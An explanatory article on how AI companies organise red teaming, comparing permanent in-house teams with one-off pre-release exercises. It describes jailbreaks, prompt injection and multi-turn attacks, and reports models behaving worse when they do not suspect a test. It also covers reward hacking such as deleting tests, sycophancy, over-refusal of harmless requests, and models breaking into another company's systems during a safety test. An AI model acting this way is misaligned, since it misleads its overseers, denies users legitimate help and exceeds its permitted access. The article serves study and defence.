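# Permanent internal red teams and one-off exercises for deployed AI

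## What is a red team, and what makes it permanent or one-off?

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack or challenge its own system, plan or claim, to find weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and banks use red teams. Companies that build AI models use them to learn how a chatbot or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as producing text) can go wrong. Some of these companies keep a permanent red team, which has a continuing mandate, staff and budget, and keeps testing a product while the public uses it. A company can also run a one-off exercise, instead of a permanent team or alongside one. Such an exercise has a fixed start, end and scope, and usually takes place shortly before a release.

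The blue team defends the system and fixes the problems the red team finds. The product team builds and ships the system and is responsible for its schedule and success. At a small company, the same engineers may do both jobs, and the US Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) uses "blue" for whoever owns the activity being challenged. For AI products, it helps to distinguish the two teams because a good finding usually helps the defenders but may delay the product team's launch.

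### From war games to AI models

The "red" in "red team" comes from war-gaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces were Prussian forces and red pieces were the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice reached computing in the 1960s, when people began sharing machines and one user's program might read another's secrets. RAND staff tried to get around the controls on these systems, and in 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to do the same, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams attack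 classified systems. AI companies later borrowed the term from computer security, and in 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacking conference DEF CON tried to make large language models produce harmful content, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

In computer security, a red team imitates a particular kind of attacker and tries to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. In AI, many people use the term more loosely, for any group that tries to "break" a model by getting unwanted output from it, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in December 2024. The participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some red teamers and researchers argue that it need not,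 because the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an attacker. The descriptions in the interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) also vary, with testers at contracted outside firms describing simulated attacks aimed at technical risks and others comparing the job to that of a content moderator or a security guard. Standards bodies are still working on the terminology. Part 7 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a specification on red teaming whose scope includes definitions and terminology, entered the standards process in April 2025.

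### Duration, employer, reporting line and access

The phrase "standing internal red team" combines four properties: how long the team lasts, who employs its members, whom it reports to, and how much access it has to the system. The Defense Science Board treated these as separate choices. A team can be short-lived or standing, its members can come from inside or outside the organisation, its reporting line can vary, and its access is a "control variable" that a sponsor can increase or reduce.

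Military red teams have combined permanence, independence and access to information in different ways. The US Navy has run a red team programme to study the vulnerabilities of its ballistic missile submarines since the early 1970s. The programme is permanent, belongs to the Navy and has access to the details of the submarines, but it answers to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management. A commission that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998 was temporary and external, created by Congress, but it used the same data on missile threats as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The US missile defence organisation ran a programme for over ten years in which teams of about half a dozen young officers and civil servants tried to build devices that would defeat American defences. Each team was temporary, with new participants for every mission, and none received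 classified information about the system it was trying to beat.

AI companies also mix these properties. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that they use both in-house and external specialists to probe models before release. They summarise the results in public documents called system cards. An internal team may therefore run only one-off exercises. Two other arrangements also use outsiders. A bug bounty pays them for each valid weakness they report. An embedded evaluator works with insider access for a period while keeping an outside employer and some right to publish. The table gives the usual form of each arrangement, though contracts and company structures vary.

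| Arrangement | Duration | Employer | Reporting line | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent in-house team | Open-ended | The AI company | A company manager, inside or outside the product team's chain of command | Potentially deep, including unreleased models and internal tools |
| Contracted pre-release exercise | Days or weeks | An outside firm | The company that commissioned the work | Whatever the contract grants, often a near-final model |
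| Bug bounty | Often open-ended | None; the company pays per valid finding | Company staff who judge the reports | Usually the same as any user's |
| Embedded evaluator | Weeks or months | An outside organisation | The outside employer, under terms agreed with the company | Insider access for the period |

A bug bounty and a permanent team can both run for years but have little else in common. An embedded evaluator may have as much access as a member of staff but be employed elsewhere. If a permanent team finds more problems than a contractor does, the reason may be the extra time or the access to internal tools. A company could give a contractor the same access without making anybody permanent. Employment also has its own effects. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff red teamers have job security and tend to understand how the models work, but may be unable to refuse a request or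 to raise concerns in public without breaching a confidentiality agreement.

### What AI red teamers look for

The most familiar target is harmful output, meaning text, images or other content that could hurt somebody or that breaks the law or the company's rules. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about a religious minority with an insult, even if the user didn't want one. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get past a model's safety restrictions, such as talking an assistant into giving advice about poisons it would normally refuse to give.

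In a prompt injection, a hostile instruction is hidden in material that the system reads for a task. For example, a sentence planted in a web page could make an assistant recommend a product when a user asks for a summary of the page. The user may never learn what happened. Data leaks expose information that the system should have withheld, such as when a customer service bot shows one customer another customer's address, or a model reproduces private records from its training data. Tool misuse becomes possible once a model can take actions. An agent connected to a payment system, for instance, might issue a refund that nobody authorised.

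These categories overlap because some describe methods of attack (jailbreaks and prompt injections) and others describe results (leaks, harmful output and unauthorised actions). A single attack can therefore fall into two categories, and two teams can count the same weakness differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends that testers of high-risk systems write down beforehand what will count as success (such as leakage, unauthorised tool use or a breach of policy) and whether they are acting as an insider or an outsider.

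AI systems can fail without an attacker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement its support chatbot made to an ordinary customer. A subtler case is reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose, as when a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional security has little practice with threats of this kind, because the software itself is the adversary. They compare it most closely to the insider threat, an employee who works against the employer.

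A red team delivers findings, which are documented weaknesses that others can reproduce. Remediation means repairing a weakness and confirming with a new test that the repair holds. In ordinary software, a small change to the code is often enough. AI weaknesses are harder to fix, and Sinha and colleagues call many of them unpatchable. Researchers have known for over a decade that slight alterations to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress towards a general fix. The resulting advice is to record the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate instance, block the known instances, and put further safeguards around the model. Even then, the work is never quite finished, because a new instance of the same class may turn up at any time.

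### Red teaming, benchmarks and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare two models. A red team gives up that comparability so that it can adapt its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the main advantage of red teaming is that testers can design inputs for a particular system and look for its worst behaviour. But the results depend heavily on the circumstances. The same report says that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all affect the outcome. CSET suggests partly addressing this by also running the same exercise on a version of the model without its safeguards. The difference between the two results measures what the safeguards contribute.

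Even a red team that is free to adapt its methods cannot show that no weaknesses remain, and testers with little time or access miss a good deal. A successful jailbreak proves that a rule failed, but most red team reports do not establish how much danger followed from the failure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects that exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely examine what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

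Monitoring tracks what happens in real use. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a layer of protection alongside the safeguards that developers build in during training and at deployment. A monitor can detect only events that have occurred, and it may miss a rare attack that resembles normal traffic. A red team tries attacks before real attackers do, but it may spend weeks on one that no criminal would use. Testers can use logs of real use to decide what to attack, and their staged attacks test whether the monitor raises an alarm. Shadow mode falls between monitoring and red teaming. An agent receives real inputs but developers block its actions, so its mistakes are recorded but do no damage.

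AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from a real deployment and behave differently in each. Good behavior in a test before release may therefore predict behavior afterwards less well than it seems to, which is a newer reason to want evidence from real use. A permanent team's attacks are also tests, so they have the same problem, but the team can arguably make them look more like the traffic around them.

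### Why a deployed product is a moving target

A hypothetical shop tests its AI assistant in a two-week exercise in March and finds nothing serious. In April the supplier updates the underlying model, so the same question may get a different answer. In May the shop's engineers rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and leave out a rule about discounts. In June they connect the assistant to customers' order records and a refund tool, so a successful attack, which could previously produce only bad text, can now move money. They also let the assistant read product reviews, which strangers write and which can contain prompt injections. In July the shop opens in two more countries. In August somebody publishes a new jailbreak, which makes the March result less useful even without a change to the product.

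Woolslayer, in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, gives much the same list: updated models, changing safeguards, shifting integrations and new data flows. Woolslayer's employer, HackerOne, sells continuous testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but writers who don't sell testing agree on the main point. CSET calls the result of an exercise a snapshot and expects it to change with the model, the safeguards and the members of the red team. Majumdar and colleagues add that no amount of testing before release can predict how threats and users will develop. They also note that most testing is in English, which makes the shop's move abroad riskier than it looks.

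New connections between parts of a system deserve the most attention because they create weaknesses that no part has alone. Testing a language model in isolation, for example, will miss a failure that arises when the model exchanges data with a search engine. The problem is worse when several agents work together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings can often fail in more complex ones, where red teaming is particularly difficult. Testers have been slow to examine these connections. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning and exploitation of ordinary software that a real intruder would try. Guidance has since widened.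 The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, covers applications and agents as well as models, and its eight phases run through to remediation.

All this is a strong argument for testing again after a change, but a weaker one for a permanent team. A company could commission a short exercise after every major update, and CSET mentions regular exercises as one way to keep track. A permanent team could also spend the whole year on the next model and neglect the one people are using.

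### Four tests

A company choosing between permanent and one-off red teaming, or combining them, has to compare which kinds of weakness each finds, how serious they are, and how much work it takes to find them. It also has to consider how independent the testers are. The Defense Science Board saw some red teams fail through capture, in which the people under test come to shape what the red team examines and reports, and others fail because they were so far removed from decisions that nobody listened. Finally, the company has to consider the incentives of both the testers and the people who must make the repairs, since a product team will resist even a sound finding if it means missing a deadline.

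The last test is evidence that the red team had an effect, which is the hardest evidence to find. The young engineers in the missile defence programme built working countermeasures, and several flew in actual tests, but the Board still could not tell whether their work had made much difference to the defences.

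## What does a pre-release exercise find, and what does it miss?

Much of what an exercise can find depends on choices the company makes before testing begins. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI makes these choices when it brings in outside testers. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

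### From choosing testers to deciding on release

The company decides whom to invite based on its open questions about the model and a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, to whom and how. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias in images. OpenAI's own staff generally choose the initial topics because they have seen the early test results, and the outsiders can then narrow or widen the list. The exercise will therefore miss any risk that nobody at the company has thought of unless an outsider raises it.

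The company then has to decide which version of the model to give testers. An early version without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do while there is still time to change its training, but it may answer poorly, and later changes can make the findings obsolete. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get, but it may lack the systems that detect abuse and enforce the rules in the live product. The complete system exists only once the public is using it, so pre-release testers always work on an approximation. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

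Testers also need enough time. For the previous model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave evaluators 10 business days of access, according to METR (2026). Whether that is long enough depends on how well the company has protected the model. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that stopped after an hour would have broken the older model but not the newer one, and might have concluded that the problem was gone. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising computing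 costs are putting pressure on testers.

OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and fixed topics and threat models when it wants to check known ones. The interface also affects the results, because testers with programming access can send prompts in bulk, while those using the ordinary product behave more like its users. Each tester records the prompt, the response, the type of problem, how serious it seems and why.

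OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. They also turn some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, they took prompts from the red team, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used another GPT-4 system to check whether the product refused or safely rewrote the bad requests. A one-off exercise can therefore produce a test that the company runs on every later version, although the test covers only the kinds of problem already found.

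Finally, the company decides whether, when and how to release the model. OpenAI paused its GPT-6 Astra model about a month before release, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Further tests convinced the company that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, sets out the stronger safeguards the company required for release. A company can also release a model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these are the same model, but Fable blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers get direct access to Mythos.

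Companies sometimes publish an unwelcome result and release the model anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the live product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it with safeguards. That may well have been reasonable, but publishing a finding doesn't prove that the company fixed the problem.

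### Sixteen hours with a new model

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, describes an exercise in biology and materials that used rarer skills than most. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and submit a report. Some teams consisted of bacteriophage experts. Graders scored the reports and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

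They put it at 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely related to the problem, and it overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were novel and which technical details mattered.

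This exercise tests how much a capable person gains from the model, which a jailbreak alone cannot show. The results still depend on estimates by graders and participants, and participants who have just spent 16 hours with an assistant may not be the best judges of how well they would have done without it. The teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which may have lowered the scores. If so, the model could do better once those problems are fixed.

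Anthropic judged that the model remained below its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference was designed for breadth. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied language models, and 2,244 people sent them more than 165,000 messages, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). In a White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls it the first public event of its kind.

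*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and that the winners received a graphics card. One task was to persuade a model playing a company's systems administrator to grant administrator rights. Another was to make a model claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's license. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) counts 20 challenges. It describes how one contestant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

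Anyone who attempted all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each, so the format favoured quick tricks over attacks that take patience. It also covered only text. But few companies could assemble that many outsiders with such varied ideas about what to type.

The results came out in stages. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers had shared information with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus by 29 August 2023. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) discussed the full analysis, a report by Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, on 3 April 2024, almost eight months after the event. Humane Intelligence also put the conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its report describes them as the largest "semi-public" collection of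 their kind, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

A developer could use a conversation like Bowman's to block that trick and could add it to the tests for later models. But a 50-minute session is too short for an engineer to fix a weakness and the same contestant to attack it again, so the event could not confirm that a fix worked. The report also appeared eight months later, which is a long time for a chatbot, so its general lessons were probably more useful by then than any weakness in the versions that people had attacked. The report is better evidence of what a crowd can find in a weekend than of what companies do with the results.

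### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, although its testers had doubts about the update. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

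The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how it used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one.

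Before release, the company ran several kinds of check:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see whether it seemed helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
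- In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

OpenAI also uses internal and external red teams, but only for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and does not mention any red teaming of it.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and company researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

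OpenAI then chose to trust the favourable numbers over a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

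OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain versions early. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated and A/B tests, check more closely whether models follow its published principles, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

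This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how many testers had doubts or how sycophantic the model became. But it is an admission against the company's interest, which makes the main facts easier to believe. Those facts don't clearly support having a permanent red team, because the people who noticed something were already on staff and lacked a rule that would have let their doubts stop the launch. A permanent red team without such a rule could have been overruled in the same way. The case for testing after release is stronger, because two days of real use exposed a problem that the whole pre-release procedure had let through. Exposing it didn't require an attacker, and a team trying to extract bomb recipes would have had little reason to notice a model that agreed with everybody.

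### Models that suspect a test

Pre-release testing missed the sycophancy because nobody measured it. Even a good measurement can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. In a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own audit of the model found that such awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5 (reported in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

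These percentages measure different things. The British figure is how often the model considered the possibility. For the Anthropic figure, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states, and a second system judged whether the awareness was connected to something the model did. Neither figure shows how much better or worse the model would have behaved if it had suspected nothing. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even of its direction, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the other results.

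In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference with the older Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a model that recognises a pre-release exercise will look more honest than it is.

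Testers can look for signs that a model suspects a test in the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this check is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are declining, some faster than expected. Testers can also make the setting more realistic, with working tools and long tasks, but testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

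### What a short exercise does well

Outsiders notice things that developers have stopped seeing or never thought to look for. Testers who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Testers of an early DALL-E system got around its ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the system's safeguards in response before releasing it.

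A launch date helps because a serious finding before it can still affect whether the company releases the model. After the launch, engineers have to weigh fixing the same problem against all their other work. But the date also puts pressure on the testers, especially when the people who want to launch control the testers' time and access.

Short exercises also give a company access to specialists, such as bacteriophage experts, whom few companies need all year. OpenAI asked scientists to judge whether its o1 models could develop biological experiments, and it has used specialists in law, medicine and regional politics. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exercises like theirs are expensive and that smaller organisations may be unable to run them. They add that outside experts may have their own research or business interests, and that early access can give them an unfair advantage.

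A one-off exercise can also produce a public report, such as a system card, that lets outsiders examine the company's reasoning. A permanent team's work may be recorded only in private repair tickets. Mowshowitz and cheema could criticise Anthropic's conclusions because Anthropic had published some of its evidence. Such a report is still a company document. Anthropic could review and edit the METR summaries in its system cards, though METR wrote the first drafts and approved the final text.

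### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent exercises at AI companies and a large body of research. They found disagreement over what "red teaming" means and open questions about what part it could play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively internally. But they say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, a precaution that makes people feel safe without making them much safer. Instead of a single definition, they offer a bank of questions for people who plan exercises.

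Practitioners have conceded much of this. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper and agree that red teaming is "not a panacea", partly because a model may change soon after the test. They want companies to combine it with other kinds of evaluation and with thresholds set by outsiders. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft's red team, acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether the practice works. Their response is more practical, with eight lessons and a set of case studies from more than 100 products. They argue for imitating real attacks on the whole system, not just the model.

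The case studies are good evidence that a skilled team can find real weaknesses. They are weaker evidence on the disputed questions of how much safer the products became and what the team missed. An author who runs a red team also has reason to choose cases where it did well.

The criticism therefore applies most strongly when companies cite an exercise in public. "We red-teamed the model" could describe an afternoon with five contractors or a month with fifty specialists. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a company might disclose which version it tested and when, what the testers looked for, what backgrounds they had, and which findings influenced its decisions. With those details, a reader can judge the work. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to state which result would have changed the decision, which is the hardest detail to supply. A company can choose that result before the testers start,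 when nobody knows whether it will be inconvenient.

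## How does a permanent red team inside an AI company work?

Microsoft has had a permanent AI red team since 2018. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, began with cybersecurity experts who looked for weaknesses in the usual way. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi, also at Microsoft, led researchers who studied whether generative AI could do harm without an attacker. The two groups joined forces, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the team included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Microsoft still has a separate red team for ordinary cybersecurity, and the two teams work together more and more closely because AI agents combine both kinds of risk.

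### How the team chooses what to attack

Microsoft releases far more AI features than its red team can attack. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods only partly overlap, and one operation can cover several products, but the team clearly attacks only a small share of releases. For most of the rest, Microsoft relies on product teams' assessments and automated tests.

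The red team concentrates on "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios". According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's pre-release reviews and red teaming in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to business customers. They also covered every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models. For the most capable models, the company lists dangerous capabilities to watch for, works out how each could lead to harm, and uses the answers to guide the red team, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

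Microsoft's "Sensitive Uses" programme gives extra scrutiny to systems that could injure somebody, affect their legal status or restrict their rights. One such system was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings from a user's account. The red team and the programme's reviewers identified the main risks, which included jailbreaks, prompt injection and inaccurate work. The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. For example, Cowork must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft offered the agent to early customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

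In this case, the red team helped decide what to test, but the product team measured how well its own product did. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but doesn't say how much higher or what it was compared with.

Choosing products by novelty and impact makes sense when specialists are scarce, but it can miss a minor change to a product that millions of people use. A rule like Microsoft's might well have missed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle.

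### Eighty operations, and then a hundred more

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. SC Media gives the split as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three-quarters of the work was therefore on products built around a model.

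Microsoft says its red team did 1.5 times as much testing in 2025 as in 2024. If both counts define an operation the same way, the team carried out about 70 operations in 2024, and most of the experience behind the January 2025 paper was recent.

These figures measure the red team's effort. They don't show how many weaknesses it found, how serious they were, how many Microsoft repaired, or how long the repairs took. An outsider can see from these figures that the team is growing but can't tell whether the products are getting safer.

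### From first probe to repair

The team describes every test in the same five parts. The table shows these parts for one of the paper's five case studies, about an application that used AI to process video.

| Part | What it records | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An AI application that accepts uploaded videos |
| Actor | The person the tester imitates | A hostile user |
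| Technique | What that person does | Uploads a specially made file |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | An outdated piece of video software |
| Impact | What could happen as a result | The attacker gains powers inside the system that users should not have |

The testers began with the ordinary software around the AI model. They found an old version of FFmpeg, a common tool for converting video, with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Because the server is inside the company's network, its requests can reach machines that the attacker could not contact directly. In this application, a malicious video file was enough to start the attack.

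The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and ran it in an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage if someone finds another.

Only this one of the five case studies reports a repair, and it doesn't report a second attack to confirm that the repair worked. The weakness was also unusually easy to fix because a newer version of the faulty part already existed.

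The five parts can also describe failures that involve no attacker. In another case study, the team examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Here the actor is an ordinary user, the technique is a conversation, and the impact is on the user's wellbeing. A security report designed only for break-ins would have no obvious place for this kind of failure. A single format also makes it easier to notice when several attacks depend on the same weakness, so engineers can address the cause instead of blocking the attacks one by one.

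The red team finds problems but does not fix them. In Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who directs the team's operations, compares it to an indicator light that shows something is wrong. Other staff measure the problem, and the product team, like a mechanic, fixes it. Engineers responsible for security across many products can also build a defence that those products share. In 2024, Ray described a similar sequence, in which a measurement team judged how serious a finding was before others dealt with it.

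This arrangement lets specialists concentrate on breaking systems. It also means that a finding has to pass through at least two other groups, each with its own priorities, before it makes users safer.

### Break-fix cycles on the Phi models

Microsoft used its red team repeatedly while it trained Phi-3, a family of models released in April 2024. The smallest can run on a phone. Microsoft let anyone download the models, so it could not count on repairing every copy later. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the process as a "break-fix" cycle with five steps:

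1. Staff collect examples of safe answers to train the model on. Some come from public datasets, and others address problems that the red team has reported.
2. They mix these with ordinary examples and train the model, first to imitate good answers and then to prefer the better of two answers.
3. They test several versions and choose the most promising.
4. The red team attacks the chosen versions.
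5. Staff use the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should correct.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" asked directly for harmful content, while an "intermediate adversary" tried to disguise the request, for instance by putting it in code or using a published jailbreak. The testers tried single messages and longer conversations. In a technique called Crescendo, they began with innocent questions and gradually moved towards the harmful one. They also ran the same tests on competing models from Google, Meta and Mistral, to see whether Phi-3 was riskier than models people could already download.

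The testers worked independently of the people who trained the model. They took their categories of harm from company policy, which did not always match the categories in the training data. The trainers therefore could not prepare the model for the attacks just by covering their own categories.

Microsoft then compared the models before and after several rounds, using prompts from the red team. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. Some of the training examples were meant to correct problems that the same red team had found, so the figure is better evidence that Microsoft fixed known weaknesses than that the models could resist an unfamiliar attack.

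The safer models could also be annoying to use because they refused some harmless requests. On a public test called XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful requests but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 model refused 81.5% of the harmful requests and 2.4% of the harmless ones. A red team that reports only successful attacks would miss this problem, because a model that refused every request would appear to have no failures.

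The team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer multilingual model. It usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks. But when testers led it through a role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tried, including English.

Microsoft's aim in repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. It does not expect them to make a model unbreakable. The company notes that people sometimes call this process "purple teaming", because the attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together.

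The Phi work is good evidence for repeating red teaming, since Microsoft found that several rounds dealt with many more risks than one round of training usually does. It is weaker evidence for a permanent team, because Microsoft did not compare its own staff with a contractor hired for the same number of rounds, who might have reduced the risks about as much.

### Permanent staff, temporary tests

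Although the team is permanent, much of its work consists of pre-release exercises. Westerhoff says it works with product developers "before anything ships out to anyone who can use it". The team designs each operation around one product and what that product can reach. To the product team, this can look much like a one-off exercise run by colleagues.

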